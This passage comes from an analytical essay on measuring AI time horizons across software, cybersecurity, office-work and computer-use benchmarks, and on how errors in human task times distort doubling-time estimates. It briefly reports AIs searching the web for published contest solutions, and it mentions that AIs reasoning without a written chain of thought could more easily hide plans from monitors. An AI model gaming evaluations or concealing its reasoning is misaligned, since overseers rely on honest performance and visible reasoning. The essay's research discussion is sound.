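The agreement is encouraging because the tasks are so different from METR's. The human times are less trustworthy, partly because the four models' estimates sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten. The author also showed the models code that AIs had written to reach various scores, to help them judge how hard each score was. If a model estimated a long human time because few AIs had reached a score, the AIs' failures would have influenced what is supposed to be a human scale. The interval for the doubling time doesn't cover such errors, because the author calculated it by resampling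 the 17 problems, and resampling can't detect a bias that all the estimates share.

### Correcting the estimates

Before looking at the models' answers, the author made his own guesses for three of the problems. His times were shorter than the models' by a factor of 3 at the 25% score level and 8 at the 95% level. He is fairly sure that the models overestimate the time needed to reach the highest levels on those problems, because a person with weeks or months could label the data by hand or work out how it was generated, and would probably finish sooner than the models predict. He is less sure about the lowest levels.

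He then used his guesses about three problems to scale down the models' estimates for all 17. This made the horizons three to eight times shorter, which puts them close to METR's, though he thinks the similarity is probably a coincidence. The scaling also raised the doubling time to 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8, and changed the growth rate by almost a fifth.

It is also unclear whether the correction improves the data. The author fitted GPT-5's horizon separately at low, medium and high score levels to test whether human time tracks difficulty for AIs. The high levels gave shorter horizons, and his correction widened the gap. He suspects that part of the gap is real. Two tasks could take a person equally long but differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, because a modest score may take hours of routine coding, which an AI does easily, while a top score may need one clever idea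 and very little code.

Experts can also underestimate how long tasks take. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 8 to 16 hours, averaging 12.5. The analysts who did them took between 6.5 and 35 hours, averaging more than 18. The estimates were for someone working efficiently in a familiar routine, while the analysts had to follow unfamiliar marking guides, and some also had to prepare presentations. Using the estimates would make an AI's time horizon on such tasks look too short.

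### Answers without written reasoning

Estimated times also let researchers measure horizons for quite different abilities. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* applies METR's method to easy mathematics problems that AIs must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT). For human times, it uses Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical AIME contestant would need. The researcher found these estimates roughly reasonable but would have preferred measured times. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, also tests AIs without written reasoning and assembles human times for many datasets.

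Such a horizon is still expressed in human minutes, but it measures a different ability. METR's agents can reason in writing, run commands, read the error messages and try again, while an AI that must answer immediately has to find the solution before it produces its first word. Redwood Research is interested in this ability because an AI that can reason without writing anything down could more easily hide its plans.

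Models' abilities with and without written reasoning needn't improve at the same rate, because the reasoning models that lead the recent trend depend on writing out their reasoning. A doubling time measured without written reasoning therefore wouldn't confirm METR's trend if it were similar or count against it if it were longer.

### Which errors change the doubling time?

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the number of doublings stays the same, but if the factor varies with task length, the number of doublings also changes. The WeirdML endpoints, which are 32 months apart, show how large this effect can be.

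| Correction to the human times | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 minutes | 37.7 hours | 6.6 | 4.9 months |
| Divide all times by 4 | 6 minutes | 9.4 hours | 6.6 | 4.9 months |
| Divide short times by 3 and long ones by 8 | 8 minutes | 4.7 hours | 5.1 | 6.2 months |
| Leave short times alone and multiply long ones by 1.44 | 24 minutes | 54 hours | 7.1 | 4.5 months |

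Dividing all the task times by four shortens Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by more than a day without changing the growth rate. The next correction uses the author's factors of 3 and 8 and adds more than a month to the doubling time. His result was 5.7 months because he applied the factors by score level, and high-scoring tasks aren't always long. The factor of 1.44 in the last row is the ratio between the estimated and actual average times in *FrontierFinance*. If only long tasks ran over their estimates by that much, the true growth would be slightly faster than it appeared.

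An error in human times that affects only tasks above a certain length can also make the trend appear to bend. Suppose the true horizon doubles every five months, or 2.4 times a year. If, over one year, the leading AIs move into a range where the recorded human times are twice as long as they should be, the measured horizon doubles 3.4 times that year, and the doubling time appears to fall to three and a half months. Once all the leading AIs are in that range, measured growth returns to its old rate. METR's newest horizons are the most exposed to this error because they depend most on estimated times.

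## Does the trend hold for cybersecurity tasks?

AIs' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks also double every few months. The two studies with the best data on how long the tasks take humans give recent doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months. Both trends are slower than METR's for AIs released over the same period, one only slightly and the other by half.

METR's own suite already includes cybersecurity tasks. But here people outside METR chose the tasks, worked out how long they take humans, and ran the AIs themselves, which few other checks on METR's measurements have done.

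### A hobby replication

Peters, a software engineer, made the first attempt at his own expense and described it as a rough research note. His *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applies METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. In two of them, CyBashBench and NL2Bash, the tasks are to write terminal commands, which takes a person seconds or a few minutes. The other three, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and CyBench, are collections of capture-the-flag problems and supply all the longer tasks.

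Peters ran nine AIs once on each task, except that he assumed two very old ones would fail every contest problem. He then fitted a logistic curve to each AI's results. The 50% horizon of the leading AIs doubled about every five months and reached six minutes by mid-2025, about a tenth of the 60 minutes METR had reported for software tasks.

An exponential trend fits Peters's time horizons with an R² of 0.94, but it is based on only seven AIs, three released by March 2022 and four from June 2024 onward. A line through two separate clusters will usually fit well, whatever happened in between. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and the early Claude and Gemini models, but the companies had withdrawn them.

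With one attempt per task, luck also affects the ranking. The small model o4-mini ranked slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no obvious errors and attributed the result to chance.

### Why first-solve times shorten the horizon

Peters had real human times for only the 40 CyBench tasks. These were first-solve times, meaning how long the first team in the original contest took to submit the answer. METR averages the times of everyone who succeeds, so the two measures aren't comparable.

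Suppose 100 teams attempt a problem that takes a typical team six hours, and their times vary by a factor of two per standard deviation. The fastest team will be about 2.5 standard deviations quicker than the typical team, or 5.7 times as fast, so the first-solve time is a little over an hour. An AI that solves half of all such problems gets a horizon of about one hour if first-solve times are used, while METR's method would give it six.

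Peters also used CyBench problems as reference points when he estimated times for the other two contests with help from an AI model, so any error in the first-solve times probably spread to another 150 tasks. When a LessWrong commenter raised the problem, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's.

His limits on tool calls (commands or other actions) may have shortened the horizons further. He ended each contest attempt after 15 or 25 calls, so an AI that was making slow progress counted as a failure.

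Some errors instead inflate the measured time horizons. When a team solves several problems in turn, its first-solve times on the later ones include the time it spent on the earlier ones. The problems are also public, so AIs may have seen solutions in training. Peters caught several AIs searching the web for published solutions before he restricted their internet access.

He also suggested that hacking might be harder for AIs than programming, because one wrong step can ruin an attempt and there is little feedback. The follow-up study suggests that most of the tenfold gap came from how he measured it.

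### Ten professionals and two more benchmarks

In late 2025, Peters and a collaborator, Jack Payne, planned to fix the weaknesses of the first study with three to five attempts per task and professional time estimates. They also added two benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, based on vulnerabilities in real software. Contest problems were becoming too easy by then, since Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of its selection from CyBench on the first attempt.

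Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of Peters's grants, published the new study in 2026. Peters describes the funding in the comments on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Joel Becker of METR fully funded that grant and said that Peters's work had excited his METR colleagues more than that of any other outsider building on METR's work. The study therefore isn't entirely separate from METR, though the results aren't METR's own.

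*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the main results. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months among leading AIs released since 2019, and every 5.7 months among those released since 2024. The newest AIs, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

The study used 291 tasks. Clark describes the task times as estimates calibrated by ten security professionals, and Peters says he spent about $10,000 on these experts. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its contractors, that would buy 100 to 200 hours of work, enough to time someone on only 20 to 40 five-hour tasks. Many of the times for the longer tasks are therefore probably still estimates, though from better-qualified people.

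An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the range of human times on each benchmark. The summary is a weak source, but comparing its ranges with Peters's original ones is informative.

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 10 seconds to 18 minutes |
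| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Not included | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Not included | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

On the three contest benchmarks, the shortest times rose about twentyfold or more. The longest times rose at most fourfold, and on CyBench they fell. Part of the change may come from the choice of tasks, since Lyptus used about half as many as Peters. But some of the old estimates were surely too short, because ten seconds is barely enough time to read a contest problem.

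### The two versions agree less than they seem to

Peters's five-month doubling time is measured from GPT-2 in 2019. The comparable Lyptus figure is 9.8 months, almost twice as long. Lyptus's 5.7-month figure is closer to Peters's but covers different years, so the similarity doesn't show that the result was replicated.

The starting point explains most of the difference. Extending Peters's trend backward from six minutes in June 2025, halving every five months, gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds. That is shorter than any task in his study, so the extrapolation could be wrong by a large factor. Lyptus's chart puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Going from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours takes about 8.5 doublings in a little over six years, or one every nine months.

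Lyptus's longer times for simple commands would raise GPT-2's horizon, but probably by a factor of ten at most. The two starting points differ by a factor of about 1,000, and the rest of the gap may come from fitting a curve to an AI that fails almost every task. So neither long-run figure is strong evidence. Lyptus tested only three AIs from before 2024 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), so its speed-up since 2024 also depends heavily on them.

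The level of the horizons also changed. Extrapolating back eight months from early 2026 at Lyptus's recent rate gives a horizon of about 70 minutes for mid-2025. The true trend line is somewhat lower, because the newest AIs are above it, but Lyptus's mid-2025 level is still probably several times Peters's six minutes and much closer to METR's.

### The UK government's own series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AIs, has its own set of cybersecurity tasks. It reports 80% horizons, which makes its figures look shorter than those of Peters and Lyptus. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. If the same ratio holds for AISI's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on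 them is roughly 65 to 95 minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's original suite.

AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few measured times for those six.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cybersecurity time horizon doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability, for AIs released since late 2024. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but the two estimates may cover different years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives an eight-month figure and draws on tests going back to November 2023. If the November 2025 estimate also included the slower period before reasoning models, some of the drop from 8 to 4.7 months comes from using a later start date.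 A later start date shortens METR's doubling time too.

AISI also checked whether the February result depended on any one AI. Leaving out any single AI gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range doesn't account for errors in the human times, because those times stay the same whichever AI is left out.

### A refit of METR's 80% horizons

In a footnote, AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months starting with o1-preview in September 2024, or every 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. The cybersecurity doubling time at the same reliability over roughly the same period is 4.7 months, and leaving out one AI at a time gives a range that includes 4.2. The two estimates use slightly different sets of AIs, but this is the closest match in dates and reliability between METR's trend and any of the cybersecurity studies.

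The refit uses METR's own results, so only the cybersecurity series is independent evidence.

The 4.2-month doubling time also seems to conflict with METR's 89 days (2.9 months) for AIs released since 2024. The start date probably explains much of the difference, because a trend that begins with o1-preview leaves out the one-off jump that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. METR also calculated its 89 days for the 50% horizon, before the March correction that lowered recent 50% horizons.

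### Two AIs above the trend

After February, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI says it can't tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tasks are too easy to show whether the trend holds for cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on computing effort. Without failures on the longest tasks, the fitted curve can't show at what task length an AI's success rate would start to fall. Both AIs have clearly improved on earlier ones, but their horizons could be much longer than the estimates.

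AISI has since relied more on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI must attack over many steps. It doesn't calculate time horizons from them, because in May 2026 it had only two. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two newer AIs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested them with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. This shows that progress continued after the horizon series reached its limit, but going from no successes to complete success on one range isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

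### How much does the token budget matter?

An AI's horizon also depends on how long it can keep trying. Researchers usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that an AI reads and writes. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task in its main results. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated.

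There are two reasons to treat the 10.5-hour figure cautiously. If the unsigned summary has the task lengths right, no task in the study takes longer than about seven hours, so the figure is an extrapolation. According to the same summary, Lyptus used the larger budget only on tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. Retrying only failed tasks can raise the score but not lower it, so some of the gain may come from luck.

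The size of this effect depends on how consistent the AI is. Suppose GPT-5.3 Codex always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails another third, as GPT-5 does on METR's two-hour tasks, and solves the rest half the time. A second try at every failure would raise its success rate on these tasks from 50% to 58% with no extra tokens. At a slope of 0.6, that makes the horizon almost 1.5 times as long. Lyptus reported an increase of 3.4 times, so a larger budget probably does help a lot, though by less than that figure.

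AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the company Irregular, also concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent AIs can do. In its horizon series, however, AISI deliberately limits AIs to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the newest AIs solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks results would keep improving with more.

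Extra tokens change the doubling time only if they multiply some AIs' horizons by more than others'. AISI finds that recent AIs benefit most, so a fixed budget makes growth look slower than a more generous one would. Assuming that the larger budget helps only the newest AI gives a rough upper limit on this effect in Lyptus's data. At 5.7 months per doubling, there are four doublings in the 23 months from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.3 Codex. Adding 1.8 doublings at the end cuts the doubling time to about four months.

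### Why the doubling times differ

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs released | 2019 to mid-2025 | 2019 to early 2026; 2024 to early 2026 | Late 2024 to early 2026 |
| Doubling time | About 5 months | 9.8 months; 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| METR's figure for a similar period | About 7 months | 6.4 months; 2.9 months | 4.2 months |
| Reliability | 50% | 50% | 80% |
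| Limit per task | 15 or 25 tool calls on contests | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Human times | Mostly AI-assisted estimates, 40 first-solve times | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third measured, the rest expert estimates |

The choice of years explains most of the spread within Lyptus's results and could explain some of the difference between AISI's two estimates. It can't explain why Peters and Lyptus disagree about the period since 2019. The human times and the weak early data are more likely causes of that disagreement.

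The choice of reliability level explains little of the spread in doubling times. AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability, and METR's original doubling times at those levels were also nearly identical. Lyptus and AISI used token budgets too similar to explain the difference between their results, though these budgets may help explain why both found slower growth than METR did.

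Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is still about twice METR's 2.9 months for AIs released since 2024. Even if a larger budget had its maximum estimated effect, Lyptus's figure would be about four months. METR's original suite gave 3.6 months for the same period, so the choice of tasks could account for much of the remaining gap.

The human task times add more uncertainty to the trend than the choice of AIs does. AISI's February trend covers about 17 months, or 3.6 doublings. If its human times for the harder tasks were double the correct values, and those for the easier tasks were right, the true growth would be only 2.6 doublings, or one every 6.5 months. If the harder tasks' times were half the correct values, the doubling time would be 3.7 months. Timing experts on more of the tasks whose times were estimated would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding another AI to the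 trend.

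## Where does task length fail to predict AI success?

Task length only weakly predicts AI success on written office work that an AI can do in a single reply. In the largest study of such work, the fitted curve shows AIs producing acceptable answers on about 67% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 57% of tasks that take eight hours. With a slope of 0.6, which is typical of METR's suite, success would have dropped from 67% to 9% over those five doublings of task length.

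### Six thousand tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech lab used their own tasks, human times, AI runs and graders in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), so their study shares little with METR's except the shape of the curve.

The study started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed. The 41 AIs tested, released between June 2023 and August 2025, had to answer in one reply of at most 700 words.

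The study recruited graders online who had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader confirmed that an example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated five AIs' answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AIs had written them. The study counts a score of 7 or more as success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

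The study is still collecting data, and its July 2026 version is much larger than the spring one.

| | Spring version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in human time | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Main example, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 | About 50% to 65% on tasks of three to four hours | About 60% to over 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
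| Doubling time of the horizon | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Forecast success on most text tasks if the pace continues | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The two main examples use different task lengths. For tasks of three to four hours, the July coefficients for leading AIs give a rise in success rate from about 57% to 69%. Both rates are therefore higher with the larger sample, but the gain is similar.

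Mertens and colleagues found that newer AIs improved by about the same amount at every task length, a pattern they call a rising tide. They describe METR's results as a crashing wave, in which AIs go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a particular length. Mertens told MIT Sloan that a wave suddenly knocks a few people over, while the water in his data rises gradually around everyone.

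### Why a flat curve breaks the horizon

If a whole success curve moves up, the point where it crosses 50% moves towards longer tasks, and it moves further when the curve is flatter:

doublings of the horizon = gain in log-odds / slope

A rise in success rate from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to the log-odds. In the July data, leading AIs gain 0.41 log-odds a year, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 60%. The table shows the effect of these gains under different slopes. The study's slope for leading AIs is 0.308 per tenfold increase in human time, or 0.093 per doubling.

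| Slope per doubling of human time | Doublings when success rises from 50% to 65% | Doubling time at the July version's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (typical of METR's suite) | 1.0 | 17.5 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.3 months |
| 0.1 (for illustration) | 6.2 | 2.9 months |
| 0.093 (leading AIs in the July version) | 6.7 | 2.7 months |

The July version's doubling time of 2.7 months is close to METR's 2.9 months for AIs released since 2024, but this doesn't confirm METR's result, because AIs' success rates improve at different speeds in the two studies. A slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days imply that AIs gain about 1.7 log-odds a year on METR's tasks, four times as much as in the MIT study. The horizons grow at similar rates only because success in the MIT study falls so little as tasks get longer.

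Mertens and colleagues warn about this themselves and prefer to measure progress by success rates. In the spring version of their paper, the failure rate took 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve, while the horizon doubled every 3.8 months.

The horizon's length is just as unstable. For leading AIs in the second quarter of 2024, it was three to four hours in the spring version but 20 to 30 hours with the July coefficients, even though the two versions' success rates at three to four hours differ by only about seven percentage points. By the third quarter of 2025, the July curve crosses 50% at roughly 1,000 hours, or half a working year, and 80% at two or three minutes. Nine tenths of the tasks take 25 hours or less, so the 1,000-hour figure is an extrapolation with no practical meaning.

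The time horizon also depends heavily on the pass mark. When Mertens and colleagues raised it by one point on their scale, from minimally sufficient to average quality, the spring version's horizon fell from three hours to nine minutes.

METR doesn't seem to have replied to the study publicly. However, its minimum slope of 0.25, which ruled out video questions, would probably also rule out a time horizon for this kind of work, because Mertens and colleagues found that individual AIs' curves weren't systematically steeper than the combined one.

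### Does the kind of work explain it?

Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope in METR's data and got 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time (0.33 per doubling), four times the 0.27 per tenfold increase in their own data. Their estimate for METR's data is only about half the usual slope for a single AI on METR's suite, probably because fitting one curve to strong and weak AIs together flattens it.

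METR's very short tasks don't explain the gap between its slope and the MIT study's, because leaving them out only lowers METR's slope to 0.99. The plateau between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite doesn't explain it either, because the median task in the MIT study takes 2.75 hours.

Occupations might matter more. The spring version gives separate slopes for 22 groups of occupations, some of which are below, converted to doublings.

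| Occupations | Evaluations | Success rate | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 69% | 0.28 |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 53% | 0.14 |
| Management | 1,920 | 53% | 0.09 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 56% | 0.08 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63% | 0.05 |
| Legal | 250 | 47% | 0.01 |
| Protective service | 210 | 61% | −0.05 |

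Computer and mathematical jobs are the closest to METR's tasks, yet their slope is only 0.08, so subject matter alone can't explain the disagreement. Mixing occupations doesn't seem to flatten the curve, because when Mertens and colleagues allowed for differences between occupations in the July data, the slope per tenfold increase in task length fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

Some of the flat estimates are very uncertain. Only six of the 22 slopes are clearly different from zero, but the legal slope, estimated at 0.01, could be as steep as 0.2 given its margin of error. If 0.01 were right and AIs improved at legal work at the July version's average pace, their legal horizon would double about every 11 days. In protective service, AIs did slightly better on longer tasks, so there is no length beyond which their success falls below 50%.

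### One reply or many steps

The format of the work is a more likely cause. Mertens and colleagues, much like Ord, suggest that success falls steeply when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another, as METR's tasks usually do.

In one study, the AI gets all the information at the start and writes one short reply, whether the task takes a person 15 minutes or 25 hours. A person might spend much of the 25 hours finding information that the AI has already been given, so the amount of work the AI has to do may hardly grow with human time.

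The choice of tasks probably flattens the curve further. GPT-4 and GPT-5 kept only tasks that a language model could help with and whose output is only text. A long task that requires a site visit or a week of negotiations wouldn't pass those filters, so the long tasks that remain are unusually well suited to AIs.

Mertens and colleagues give more weight to another difference, that most of METR's tasks have definite right answers and many of theirs don't. This may well matter, but it is hard to separate from how the two groups score their tasks.

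### Can graders flatten the curve?

A program scores METR's tasks by the same rule every time, while the MIT study relies on people's judgement. The study collected about 60,000 ratings on five answers to each of 12,078 examples. Nearly every answer therefore had only one grader, which makes it impossible to check how often two graders would agree.

Grading mistakes pull high and low success rates towards the middle. Suppose AIs really succeed on 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, but graders reject a quarter of the correct answers and accept a quarter of the incorrect ones. The measured success rates would be 70% and 40%, and the gap in log-odds between short and long tasks would shrink from 3.0 to 1.3.

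Graders may also miss more mistakes on long tasks. An answer to a task that would take a person three days could contain a serious error that a grader would miss in a few minutes of reading. Missed errors would make AIs look better at long tasks than they are. Having two or three experienced people grade the same answers, with enough time to check them, would show how large these effects are.

### Can errors in the human times flatten it?

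METR timed people on most of its tasks, while Mertens and colleagues asked workers to estimate the times. Random errors in these estimates flatten the curve of AI success against task length, because they mix up some short and long tasks. Most workers gave their estimates after reading the AIs' answers, but this probably had little effect on the slope, which is almost the same for estimates given beforehand.

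Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope of 1.08 and added random errors to the workers' times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

However, this test adds errors to the workers' times as if those times were correct, when they already contain errors. The reported times for the middle 80% of evaluations run from half an hour to 25 hours, and some of that spread must be error. By a rough calculation, if errors make up three quarters of the variance on a log scale, the slope falls to a quarter of its true value, from 1.08 to 0.27. That requires a median error of only about a factor of 2.4.

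An error of that size is plausible, since the errors METR found in its own estimates imply a median of about two. Workers estimating a time from a 150-word description could easily do slightly worse.

If the reported times were that inaccurate, most of the tasks would really take between one and seven hours, a much narrower range than reported. This is also plausible, because GPT-5 wrote all the examples to about the same length. Inaccurate times alone could therefore explain most of the disagreement with METR. Timing people on a few hundred of the tasks would test this directly and cost much less than repeating the whole study.

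These results don't show that AIs can take over jobs lasting half a year. Mertens and colleagues note that it can be difficult or costly to give an AI the information it needs in a real workplace. METR similarly cautions that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

### Operating a computer

Human time also only partly predicts AI success on multi-step tasks done on a computer's screen. *OSWorld 2.0* includes tasks such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and earlier reports. It sorts them by how long they take a skilled person, and separately by the average partial score of five AIs. A task counts as hard for AIs if that score is below 0.3 and easy if it is above 0.7.

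| Human time | Share of tasks that are hard for AIs | Number of tasks that fits the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 9 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | 61 |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | 38 |

Longer tasks are harder for AIs on the whole, but many short ones are hard too.

The number of steps AIs take follows human time more closely than their success does. AIs needed no more than 150 steps on 20.8% of short tasks, but on none of the tasks that take humans over two hours. The share of tasks that took 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% to 42.9%.

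Some short tasks are hard for an AI because of the perception and timing they require, so human completion time does little to predict AI success on them. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an AI works from occasional screenshots, so the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

Length matters much more when partial credit doesn't count. An AI then has to pass all of a task's checkpoints, 27 on average, so a single missed detail can fail an otherwise correct attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. No AI completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones. If the tasks under 45 minutes take about half an hour on average, this drop implies a slope of at least 0.35 per doubling, much closer to METR's than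 to the MIT study's.
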